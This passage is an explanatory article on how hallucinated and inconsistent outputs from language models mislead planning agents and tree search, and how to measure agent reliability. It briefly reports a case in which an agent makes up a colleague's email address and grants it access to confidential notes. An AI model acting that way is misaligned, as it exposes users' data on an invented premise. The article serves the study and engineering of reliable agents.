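# Hallucinated and inconsistent outputs in planning agents built on language models, and what can be done about them

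## How a language model is used inside a planner, and the two faults at issue

A planning agent is a program that compares possible sequences of actions before or while it acts. Researchers have built such programs since the beginnings of artificial intelligence, but for most of that time people had to specify in a formal language which actions existed and what each one did. Since about 2022, many builders have given part of this work to a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text from a very large number of examples. The model has learned something about web shops, kitchens and database servers, so nobody has to write out the rules for each. However, its output is sometimes false, and it sometimes gives different answers to the same question.

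### States, actions, goals and plans

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Automated Planning* (Aghzal, Plaku and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem as having five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T that maps a state and an action to the next state, an initial state, and a set of goal states. A state describes how things stand. A plan is a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁ that leads from the initial state s₀ to a goal state sₙ, with sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at every step.

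Take an invented case. A web shop's order service has failed after a bad software update, and an agent has to restore it. Six yes/no facts make up the state:

1. The cause of the failure is known.
2. The previous version of the software is back in place.
3. The disk has free space.
4. The database is intact.
5. The service is running.
6. Customers' requests reach the service.

All six facts start as "no", and the goal is to turn them all to "yes". In any state the agent can issue about ten commands. Six of them can each turn one fact to "yes": read the logs, roll back the update, delete temporary files, restore the database from a backup, start the service, and reconnect it to the network. The others, such as rebooting the server or emptying a cache, do not bring the goal any closer. Order also matters, because a command issued too early changes nothing. The agent cannot tell which version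 to roll back to until it has read the logs, the backup does not fit on a full disk, the service cannot start without the right software and a sound database, and reconnecting fails while the service is down.

Since no command settles more than one fact, the shortest plan has six steps. Six facts allow only 2⁶ = 64 states, but ten commands over six steps make a million sequences, and only six of those restore the service. The agent cannot try them out on a live shop, so it has to look ahead.

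Real agents also often cannot see the true state. They work from their own running record of it, which *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) calls a belief state. If a disk is full but no monitor reports it, the agent's belief state may not include that fact.

### Three jobs for the model

A planner needs three kinds of judgement to look ahead, and a language model can supply any of them. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (Li, 2025) uses the reinforcement learning terms policy, transition model and evaluator for these roles, though proposer, predictor and evaluator are plainer names.

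The proposer suggests candidate actions for a given state. It may return a single action, a batch of them, or a probability for each action on a list. In the web shop, it might narrow ten commands to three worth considering. Some planners give the proposer no list. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a planner for recovering from cyberattacks that accepts any textual description as an action, from a single command to a compound procedure. The proposer can therefore suggest actions that a fixed list would leave out, but it can also suggest commands that do not exist.

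The predictor serves as the transition function. Given a state and an action, it outputs the next state, such as the next web page, the terminal's response, or the new values of the six facts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such predictors, which it calls text world models. Some write out the entire next state. Others write only what changed, which takes much less text when a click alters three items on a long page. Their accuracy varies widely. The survey cites single-step accuracy of about 99% for models trained on the transitions of small, well-structured text worlds. Models that rely on general knowledge alone pick out the correct next state more than 75% of the time, but rarely score above 65% on tests that cover a whole procedure.

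The evaluator scores a state, an action or a complete plan, or decides whether the agent has reached the goal. Its output can be a yes or no, a number, or the share of repeated judgements that agree.

One model can do all three jobs, with a different prompt (the instructions and examples it receives) for each. Ordinary code can also do them. For the web shop, a few lines of code could replace the predictor without making errors, because the rules are known and few. Hammar and colleagues point out that a faithful simulator is rarely available for real security incidents, which is the main reason for using a language model.

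### Three designs

The simplest design asks for the whole plan at once. The prompt describes the state, the commands and the goal, and the model writes six steps. The model's only explicit role is to propose a plan. Any predicting happens as it writes, where no other part of the program can inspect it, and nothing scores the result. Early results were poor. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) cites a success rate of 1% for GPT-3 on stacking blocks into a required order, against 78% for people. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so its score doesn't show how well current models would do. With this design, though, a mistake in step two still goes unnoticed until somebody carries out the plan.

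*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name that works step by step. The model writes a thought, which is a piece of reasoning with no effect on the outside world, and then an action. It then receives an observation of what the action did, which comes from the real system instead of a predictor. The model writes its next thought with that observation in its prompt. In the web shop, the agent might write that a full disk could explain the failure, run a disk check, read "100% used", and use that result in its next thought.

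Observations help reduce invented facts. Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with reasoning alone on questions whose answers draw on several Wikipedia articles, and labelled 200 attempts by hand, half of them successful. Hallucination accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's, although 6% of ReAct's correct answers still relied on made-up facts or reasoning. Reasoning errors made up a larger share of ReAct's failures (47% against 16%), and included repeating the same thoughts and actions in a loop.

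Researchers disagree about why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed its success on simulated household tasks to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, rather than to alternating thoughts with actions, and found that substituting synonyms could hurt performance. This doesn't undermine the Wikipedia result, where the observations supplied facts the model lacked, but it is a reason not to treat a fluent thought as evidence of planning. ReAct also follows a single path, without comparing where different next steps would lead.

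In tree search, the program builds a tree in which each node is a state and each branch an action, and it uses the model's judgements to choose which branches to extend. In RAP, a system by Hao and colleagues, one language model proposed actions, predicted their results and scored them, with some help. For the block-stacking tests, ordinary code listed the legal moves, the model predicted what each would change, and the score combined the probability the model gave the move with a count of the goal conditions met. With a mid-sized open model, RAP solved 64% of problems that needed two, four or six steps, while the same model reasoning in a single pass solved almost none.

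*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) removed the predictor. Its system, LATS, carries out each candidate action in the environment and scores the resulting state. LATS roughly doubled ReAct's results on the Wikipedia questions. The method requires an environment that the program can return to an earlier state, which is easy for a text puzzle and impossible for a live database that the agent has just overwritten.

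The evaluator matters just as much. In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that tree search helps most where a reliable checker can test a finished solution, as in mathematics and programming. In those fields, they report gains of 10 to 40% over taking the model's most likely answer.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

RAP and LATS both use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. It grows the tree in rounds. Suppose that at the start of a round in the web shop, the tree has two first actions. The search has visited "read the logs" three times, with an average value of 0.6, and "delete temporary files" once, with a value of 0.5.

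*Selection.* Starting from the top, the program picks the branch with the highest value of

V(s) + w · √(ln N(p) / N(s)),

where V(s) is the average value found below state s, N(s) the number of visits to s, N(p) the number of visits to its parent, and w a weight that the builder chooses. The first term favours branches that have done well, the second those that the search has neglected. With w = 1 and four visits in all, reading the logs gets 0.6 + 0.68 = 1.28 and deleting files gets 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68. The program therefore follows "delete temporary files", despite its lower average. It repeats the choice at each level until it reaches a state with no branches yet.

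During expansion, the proposer might suggest three actions for a server with a free disk: restore the database, read the logs, or start the service. The predictor writes the state that each action would produce, which adds three nodes to the tree.

*Evaluation.* The evaluator scores the new states. Suppose the state with a restored database scores 0.8, the highest of the three. Many versions continue the search from there. RAP, for example, keeps proposing actions and predicting their results until it reaches the goal or a depth limit, and collects scores along the way.

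The program then passes the 0.8 back up the path, averaging it into the value of every state on the way to the top. "Delete temporary files" now has two visits and a value of (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. In the next round it scores 1.55, against 1.33 for reading the logs, so the search returns to the same branch and goes deeper.

When the time or money runs out, the program picks a path from the tree. Hao and colleagues got their best results by taking the path from the round with the highest reward.

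This small round took seven calls, one to the proposer, three to the predictor and three to the evaluator. Wei and colleagues report that agents typically use 20 to 50 rollouts. At seven calls per round, a single plan depends on about 140 to 350 language model outputs.

### Hallucination and inconsistency

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. Because this procedure does not check the text against the world or ensure that two draws agree, the model's outputs can be hallucinated or inconsistent.

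A hallucination is an output that looks plausible but is false or useless. The proposer may suggest switching to a standby server that the shop does not own. The predictor may show the database as restored when the disk was too full to hold it, and the evaluator may mark the goal as reached while customers still see an error page. Hammar and colleagues use the word in this sense, for response actions that appear plausible but are incorrect or unrelated to the incident. Lin and colleagues count a whole plan as a hallucination if it reads well but its logic fails. The causes they list include missing steps, unnecessary steps and steps in the wrong order. A plan that restores the database before freeing the disk is an example of wrong order.

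Inconsistency means that the same model gives different outputs for the same input. Differences in wording alone do not count, so "start the service" and "launch the service" are the same action. Inconsistency is not always an error. Two of the six correct plans for the web shop begin with different commands, so a proposer that sometimes proposes reading the logs first and sometimes deleting files first may be right every time.

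The two faults are independent. Suppose the planner sends the predictor the same question five times: what happens if the agent restores the database while the disk is full? The correct answer is that the restore fails and nothing changes.

| | The right answer appears | The right answer never appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Right: "the restore fails", five times | Wrong: "the database is intact", five times |
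| **Unstable** | Sometimes right: "the restore fails" three times, "the database is intact" twice | Wrong: "the database is intact", "half the tables are back", "the service is running" |

Asking a model the same question repeatedly reveals whether its answers are unstable. It doesn't reveal whether stable answers are correct, because five identical answers can all be wrong.

Language models sometimes give the same wrong answer repeatedly, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They tested nine models of different sizes from two families on science and trivia questions. For each question a model got wrong, they randomly sampled 15 more answers and counted the error as self-consistent only if all 15 meant the same as the original. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as model size increased, while self-consistent errors held steady or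 rose slightly. The study used factual questions rather than plans, but it shows that a builder can reduce inconsistent errors without reducing self-consistent ones.

### Why a bad plan counts as a security threat

Security research mostly concerns attackers, but *AI Agents Under Threat* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lists "planning threats" alongside hidden backdoors and malicious instructions, and attributes these planning threats solely to the model's own lack of robustness. They are plans that break the constraints a user has set, and agents are most prone to produce them when a task is long and complex.

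Part of the reason is that an agent acts with real permissions. The survey describes a case in which a user asks an agent to share confidential engineering notes with a colleague but forgets to give the address. The agent makes one up from the colleague's name and grants it access. Whoever owns that address can now read the notes, the same result as a deliberate theft. The other part is that errors can grow. Deng and colleagues report the argument that an agent's chain of reasoning can work as an "error amplifier", with each later action enlarging a small early mistake. Lin and colleagues add that such errors often sit in intermediate steps that nobody checks.

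Calling the fault a threat is useful even though it has no adversary and could simply be called a bug, because the label makes clear that screening out hostile input will not be enough. Even when the shop's operator makes an honest request, an agent acting on the false premise that the database is damaged can overwrite a day's orders with last night's backup.

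## How false and unstable outputs mislead a search

A wrong answer from the language model affects a tree search differently depending on which part of the planner receives it. Some errors make the search explore a useless branch, while others make a bad plan look like the best one in the tree.

### Impossible actions and missing ones

Suppose the proposer proposes switching the web shop to a standby server that does not exist. If the predictor predicts that the command will fail, the search loses one branch and a little time. If it instead predicts that customers will place orders through the standby server, the tree contains a one-step route to apparent success. An evaluator given only this prediction will probably score it highly.

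The goal can also be wrong before the search begins. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied language models that turn a household instruction into a formal goal for a robot. Other software then plans how to reach that goal. They altered the prompts of an existing test so that the instruction no longer matched the scene. In the harshest version, a prompt might ask for soap to be put in the washing machine when the room held only a table and a plate, so the right response was to set no goal.

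The table shows what share of the objects in the models' goals did not exist, for five of the twelve models in the harder of two simulated environments.

| Model | Unaltered prompt | Instruction also mentions an absent, irrelevant object | All the needed objects are absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 25.6% | 38.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.0% | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5% | 0.6% | 36.0% |
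| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1% | 2.2% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |

The larger models mostly ignored a stray mention of a missing refrigerator, but they often still set goals for a washing machine that wasn't there. The prompts were meant to provoke errors and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates don't show how often a current agent errs in ordinary use. Chakraborty and colleagues also told the models which objects they had invented, but this helped only partly. In the harshest version, the rate fell from 38.5% to 17.2% for Llama 3 8B, and from 52.6% to 38.2% for Gemma 2 9B.

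Some goals were wrong even though every object they named existed. In one case, the instruction was to turn on a washing machine, but the room had none, and the model's goal was to turn on the shower. A program that only checks whether every named object exists would accept this goal.

Omissions are harder to notice. The web shop repair needs all six commands, so if the proposer never lists "delete temporary files", every branch fails, however good the predictor and evaluator are. Asking for more proposals helps only if the model sometimes produces the right one. In a competition mathematics example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama 3 8B, an older open model, had an average success rate of 27% per try. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten tries would produce at least one right answer on 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never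 solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### States that cannot occur

*MEND* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of prediction error. A predictor may predict a state that no action could reach from the current one, or a state that some action could reach, but not the action in question. In the web shop, a prediction that the service is running one step after the failure is an error of the first kind, since no single command could achieve that. A prediction that reading the logs frees the disk is an error of the second kind. *MEND* deals with predictors that work on compressed numerical states instead of text, but the distinction applies to text as well.

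*MEND* counts a prediction as hallucinated if the real system has a negligible chance of moving to that state, however close the prediction comes to the truth. This definition suits planning because a single wrong fact can ruin a plan. If a prediction gets five facts right but wrongly says that the database is intact, everything the search builds on it is useless. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) instead measures the share of individual facts that the agent predicts wrongly. That share can be low even when errors in the whole state are more common. For example, a predictor that gets each of the web shop's six facts right 99% of the time, independently, gets the whole state right only 94% of the time.

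Looking ahead with a bad predictor can be worse than not looking ahead. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) describes a planner that tried sequences of actions in a predictor, then carried out the best action in the actual environment, which was also a simulation. With a predictor written as code, the planner scored 7.5, the same as with a perfect predictor. A simple rule that never looked ahead scored 5.0, and random actions averaged 3.8. With a language model predicting the next state, the planner scored 0.0 and took 86 seconds per episode.

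That zero came from a language model limited by cost to looking two steps ahead instead of three. Whenever the program could not read the model's reply, it assumed that the action had changed nothing, which would make useful actions look useless. The score therefore reflects badly formatted predictions as well as false ones, and it comes from a single small environment. Still, a planner could plausibly do worse than chance, because random actions are sometimes productive and a planner with a misleading predictor may avoid the productive ones every time.

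### Good branches dropped, bad ones kept

The evaluator can also score a branch too low as well as too high. Reading the logs changes nothing that a customer could see, so an evaluator may give that branch a low score, and the search will then rarely visit it. The exploration term in the selection formula eventually brings the search back to the branch, if the budget lasts long enough.

A score that is too high does more damage. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) had language models write database queries and short mathematical programs, and had the same model or a second one judge the results. When a wrong partial program got a high score, tree search explored little besides that program. Chen and colleagues examined 28 database questions on which tree search failed although a simpler method had succeeded. In 17 of them the evaluator had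 scored a wrong query above a right one, and in the other 11 the search had stopped before finding a right query.

They also tested a method that keeps revising one answer. In 15 of 37 such failures, the program had already written the correct query but replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

The most expensive error is to accept a failed plan as finished, because the search stops there and the agent acts.

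### Errors over many steps

In the simplest model of a long plan, each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the plan works only if every step is right. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.95, the web shop's six-step plan has a 74% chance of success, and a 20-step plan has a 36% chance.

This estimate is too pessimistic when the agent can recover. In the web shop, an agent that issues a command too early can read the error message and issue the command again later. Suppose an agent notices four in five of its wrong steps, can reverse them, and gets one more try at each. A step then succeeds with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988, and a plan of 20 steps works 79% of the time instead of 36%. To recover this way, the agent must be able to detect the error and undo the action. It cannot undo overwriting a sound database with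 last night's backup. While it searches a tree of predicted states, it cannot detect its errors, because no error message arrives until it acts.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* notes that a wrong prediction may influence later decisions. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, explains that an early mistake changes the state the agent works from and flawed intermediate results go back into the prompt, which makes further mistakes more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) manually checked earlier agents' failures for this pattern and found it in roughly 20% of those on general research questions, 33% in a simulated shop and 48% on simulated household tasks. These figures are estimates, because deciding which steps were wrong is partly a matter of opinion.

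If one error makes others more likely, errors will cluster in some runs and be absent from others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful null model rather than a confirmed law. It describes outcomes as bimodal, with runs that either go well or derail completely, and says researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers a derailment.

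An agent completes more long tasks when its errors are bunched in a few tasks than when they are spread evenly. Suppose it gets every step right on nine tasks in ten, and only half the steps right on the tenth. Its accuracy per step is 95%, and it completes 90% of 20-step tasks. If the same error rate applied independently to every step, it would complete only 36%. Builders therefore can't work out how long a plan an agent can manage from its accuracy per step, and have to run it on long tasks to find out.

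### One accepted plan in three

Suppose that the proposer writes complete plans, 10% of them valid, and that the evaluator accepts 90% of valid plans and 20% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it accepts 90 of the 100 valid ones and 180 of the 900 invalid ones. Only 90 of the 270 accepted plans, or one in three, are valid.

More searching doesn't change that proportion. Iyengar gives the exact formula. If a is the probability that a plan is both valid and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, then an agent that draws N plans and carries out a random accepted one succeeds with probability

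(a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

Here a = 0.09 and s = 0.27. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and success approaches a / s, which is one third.

| Plans drawn | At least one is valid | Agent carries out a valid plan | Agent carries out an invalid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 26% | 53% |
| 10 | 65% | 32% | 64% |
| 20 | 88% | 33% | 67% |

With 20 plans, a valid one is nearly always available, but the agent still picks an invalid one two times in three. The last column matters most on a live system. Extra search mainly makes the agent act in cases where it would otherwise have done nothing, and most of those actions are wrong. If an invalid plan does more than half as much harm as a valid one does good, it is better to switch this agent off.

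Improving either the proposer or the evaluator can raise the ceiling. If the evaluator accepted 2% of invalid plans instead of 20%, 83% of accepted plans would be valid. If the evaluator stayed the same but half of the proposed plans were valid, 82% of accepted plans would be valid.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed the same ceiling in practice. They used programming problems with two sets of tests. The short original set served as the evaluator, and a much longer set showed which accepted programs were correct. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the short set but failed the long one. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

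They then set a penalty for accepting a wrong program. When it was four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with no penalty for computing. With a high enough penalty for false acceptance, the best number was zero. The share of false acceptances also grew with the number of attempts, even though each attempt is a fresh draw. Models solve the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard problems, on which a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

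Iyengar's follow-up confirms the ceiling and adds some complications. One is that as the proposer improves, its wrong answers become harder to catch, even though a larger share of its accepted answers is correct. On one set of programming problems, the short tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna 7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A builder who swaps in a better proposer therefore has to measure the evaluator's error rates again.

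A strict evaluator can also do harm when the agent cannot try again. Iyengar added a language model that rejected doubtful repairs to an agent that repairs software. With a single attempt per task, this filter cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% because it rejected correct repairs and no second attempt followed. The best policy was to use no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more. However, the success rate counts making no repair the same as making a wrong one. For the web shop, where a wrong repair can destroy orders, a filter might be worth having even with one attempt.

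A second opinion from another model is less independent than it seems. Iyengar examined eight language models' judgments of 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

A program that picks the branch with the highest score tends to overestimate that branch's value, even if the evaluator is unbiased, because the highest score probably has a large positive error. Suppose ten branches each have a true value of 0.6, and the evaluator's scores scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the top score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, or 0.75. With 100 branches, it will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations too high, or 0.85.

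This does no harm while all the branches are equally good, but it matters when the program compares the winner's score with a fixed threshold. If the search stops at the first state that scores above 0.8, it will stop wrongly 21% of the time with ten of these mediocre states and 90% of the time with 100.

The number of branches also matters when one branch is better than the rest. If that branch has a true value of 0.7 and the others have 0.6, it gets the top score 34% of the time against nine others, but only 8% against 99. Widening the search is therefore worthwhile only if some of the added branches are better.

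In Monte Carlo tree search, averaging reduces the effect of a lucky score near the top of the tree as visits accumulate. Taking the path from the single best round, as Hao and colleagues did, loses some of this protection.

The predictor can also cause overestimates, and averaging doesn't correct them if the false state stays in the tree. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner may exploit a predictor's errors and put a high value on plans that would never succeed, which earlier research called "hallucinating value". In the web shop, a false prediction that starting the service repairs everything creates the shortest path in the tree, and the search is designed to find short paths. Even rare errors can mislead the search, because 20 to 50 rounds with three predictions each produce 60 to 150 predictions. If one prediction in 100 creates a false shortcut, and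 the errors are independent, the tree has a 45% to 78% chance of containing at least one.

Picking the top-scoring answer works better on some tasks than on others. Iyengar tested a score that combined many automatic judges. On mathematics problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when language model judges accepted or rejected each answer. On graduate-level science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, worse than the 46% to 49% from asking one judge once.

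### When more search makes the result worse

A bigger search budget can lower accuracy when the scores guiding the search are unreliable. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from primary-school mathematics problems. It used Llama2-7B as the base model, a trained network to score partial solutions, and a Monte Carlo tree search modelled on AlphaZero, a program for board games. Accuracy fell from 56.7% with a medium budget of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens to 53.6% with 16,000 to 18,000. Writing 32 complete solutions and taking the one with the highest score was about as accurate as the large-budget search (53.4%) and used 3,500 tokens.

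Ugadiarov and colleagues inspected the trees behind wrong answers and found that the search had spent most of its visits on a few branches. Larger search budgets made this worse, because the program favoured the most visited branch in its final choice.

Their system, ReSCALE, changes how the program chooses among first steps without changing the model. It adds random noise to the initial ranking and then uses Sequential Halving. With eight candidates and 24 rounds of search, each candidate gets one round, the better four get two more each, and the better two of those get four more each. This keeps any candidate from using up the budget early because of one lucky score. At the large budget, accuracy rose to 58.4%. In a separate test, removing Sequential Halving lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, and removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

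Llama2-7B dates from 2023, and current models solve such problems easily, so the percentages are of little use now. The decline was smaller on a second task, combining four numbers to make 24, where accuracy went from 84.3% to 82.9%. Even with newer models, a rule for choosing branches can cause extra computation to lower accuracy, and changing the rule can fix this without a better model.

In *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) identify two causes of wasted effort. First, the proposer tends to suggest the same step in different forms. "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" become separate branches, and the search explores both. Second, scores are unstable. They sampled ten correct solutions to the same problem and found that the scores could differ widely, especially on hard problems. A search guided by such scores may keep jumping from one line of reasoning to another and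 finish few of them. It can also get stuck in one branch, as Ugadiarov and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues merged steps with the same meaning, trained the evaluator to give steadier scores, and averaged several evaluators. With Monte Carlo tree search on primary-school problems, the combination raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.3% and cut the text generated per problem from 10,700 tokens to 2,600. Merging alone accounted for most of the reduction in text. The gain in accuracy is modest, so the main benefit for a builder is that the search generates less text.

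Misleading outputs seem to harm search most on difficult problems. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared evaluator-guided search with sampling many complete solutions. The guided search led at first, but its lead shrank as the number of samples grew and disappeared by about 16. The lead shrank faster on harder problems and on problems unlike those in the evaluator's training, which are the problems people want search for.

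### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen and colleagues measured this with an artificial evaluator that reported the true result with a fixed probability and the opposite result otherwise. They compared tree search with re-ranking, a simple method in which the model writes a few complete answers and the program submits the one with the highest score. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was right 80% of the time or less, and began to do better at about 90%.

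Real evaluators mostly fell short. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo gave the correct one the higher score in about 76% of pairs of database queries and 94% of pairs of mathematical programs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the range was 64% to 72%. When GPT-3.5 was also given each query's results, its accuracy reached about 90%, but tree search still answered only 66% of the easier database questions correctly, compared with 67% for re-ranking. With a perfect evaluator, tree search answered 76% correctly and re-ranking 71%. Tree search was also at least ten times slower. On the harder database questions, it took about five to seven minutes per question with the plain evaluators, while re-ranking took roughly 20 seconds.

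The 90% threshold is a rule of thumb, since it comes from two kinds of task and one version of tree search. Newer models probably judge plans better than GPT-4 Turbo did, and may well exceed the threshold on tasks where older models fell short. A builder can easily check this by collecting pairs of good and bad plans from the agent's own task and counting how often the evaluator prefers the good one.

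### A case where search paid off

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) got large gains from search with an evaluator that was far from perfect. Their agent used GPT-4o to carry out tasks on copies of real websites, such as finding a particular advertisement. Search raised its success rate from 24.5% to 37.0% on 200 tasks, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on the full set of 910.

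Two features of the design help to explain this. First, the agent tried each action on the real website, as LATS does, so no branch depended on an imagined state. To go back, the program reset the site and repeated the earlier actions. Second, the evaluator's score for each page was the average of 20 judgements. Success was only 28.5% with one judgement per page and 32.5% with five. Averaging reduced the noise but did not remove the errors that the judgements shared. A signal showing whether the task was really complete raised success to 43.5%.

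This study also used a baseline that was easier to beat than the one Chen and colleagues used. Most of the reported gain is measured against an agent that follows a single path. When Koh and colleagues let the same evaluator choose among several complete attempts, success levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Search still did clearly better, but its lead was 7 points, compared with 12.5 over the single-path agent.

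Koh and colleagues found that more search kept helping throughout the range they tried. Examining up to five pages before each commitment gave 32.0%, and up to 20 gave 37.0%. Ugadiarov and colleagues saw accuracy fall at much larger budgets, so the two results do not conflict. Even within the smaller range, an agent examining 20 pages may need 20 times as many calls to the model as one that does not search. Koh and colleagues also point out that on a real site, the search would have to exclude actions the agent cannot easily undo, such as placing an order.

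## Measuring an agent's errors and variation

A single run is weak evidence of how well an agent performs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in web applications, one model scored 0.80 out of 1 on an expense claim in its first run and 0.10 in its third. A second model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, so a builder's choice between the two would depend on whether they saw the first runs or the third. The same problem arises when comparing an agent before and after a change of settings, so a builder should measure the agent's errors and variation before changing anything.

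### Taking a baseline

1. Fix a set of tasks. Each needs a starting state that a program can restore, and a test of success that looks at the final state of the system instead of the agent's closing message.
2. Make the tools deterministic, so that the same command in the same state always gets the same reply. Any remaining variation then comes from the model and the servers that run it.
3. Run every task several times with the same prompt and settings.
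4. Log every action, its arguments and the reply. If the agent searches, log the proposals, predictions and scores too.
5. Score each run. Record how often the agent succeeded on each task, and separately how much its runs differed.

It is hard to write test tasks without errors. For *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote customer-service tasks for an online shop and an airline, and scored each run mainly by comparing the final database with the only correct one. To find ambiguous instructions, they ran each shop task more than 40 times and examined those on which the agent rarely succeeded. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers still found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. A wrong answer key makes a good agent appear to fail consistently. Checking the final database can also miss errors made along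 the way, such as processing a return without the customer's confirmation.

Making test tools deterministic also takes work. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes agent tests that government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran together. Some of the public test sets they used had a language model imitate the tools. Its replies varied, so the testers rewrote those tools by hand. Some of the simulated tools then proved unrealistic. An imitation of GitHub's search did not support a common search syntax, though agents often followed the real site's conventions. Real tools also time out and return changing results, so an agent will probably look steadier in this kind of test than in use. The measurement is therefore worth repeating on a copy of the real system.

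### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The simplest measure is the share of runs that succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that all of k runs on a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each task and its runs are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits programming problems, where tests can be used to find a run that worked. For the web shop, pass^k is more informative, because the same failure may recur every month and a botched repair may do lasting damage.

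To estimate pass^k for a task from n runs, of which c succeeded, take the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With nine successes in ten runs, there are 45 groups of eight, and nine of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 0.20. A tenth success would have made it 1. The estimate for a single task is therefore very rough, and only the average over many tasks is useful.

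Raising the average success rate to the power k gives the wrong value for pass^k when some tasks are harder than others. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repair tasks. The last column of the table shows what pass^5 would be if all tasks were equally hard.

| Agent's model | One run succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed | All five, if tasks were equally hard |
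|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

The true figures are so much higher because the agents solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never. The tasks in between are the ones where repeated runs give different results.

Rabanser and colleagues also measure the consistency of outcomes. For each task they take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over the tasks. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Because an agent that fails at everything gets a perfect score, the score should be reported with the success rate. Fewer runs also tend to inflate the score. An agent with a true success rate of 50% will average 0.2 with five runs per task and 0.5 with two, so only scores from the same number of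 runs are comparable.

In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) use the intraclass correlation, a measure from psychology and medicine. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than between runs of the same task. GPT-4o with web search had an intraclass correlation of 0.30 on the hardest questions of GAIA, a test for general assistants, so about 70% of the variation came from differences between runs. However, a low value can also mean that the tasks are about equally hard.

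### Comparing the actions

An agent can succeed every time and still take a different route each time. Suppose three runs on the web shop all restore the service:

| Run | Commands in order |
|---|---|
| A | read logs, roll back, delete files, restore database, start service, reconnect |
| B | delete files, read logs, roll back, restore database, start service, reconnect |
| C | read logs, roll back, delete files, start service (fails), restore database, start service, reconnect |

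There are three distinct action sequences. B diverges from both A and C at step 1, and A and C first diverge at step 4.

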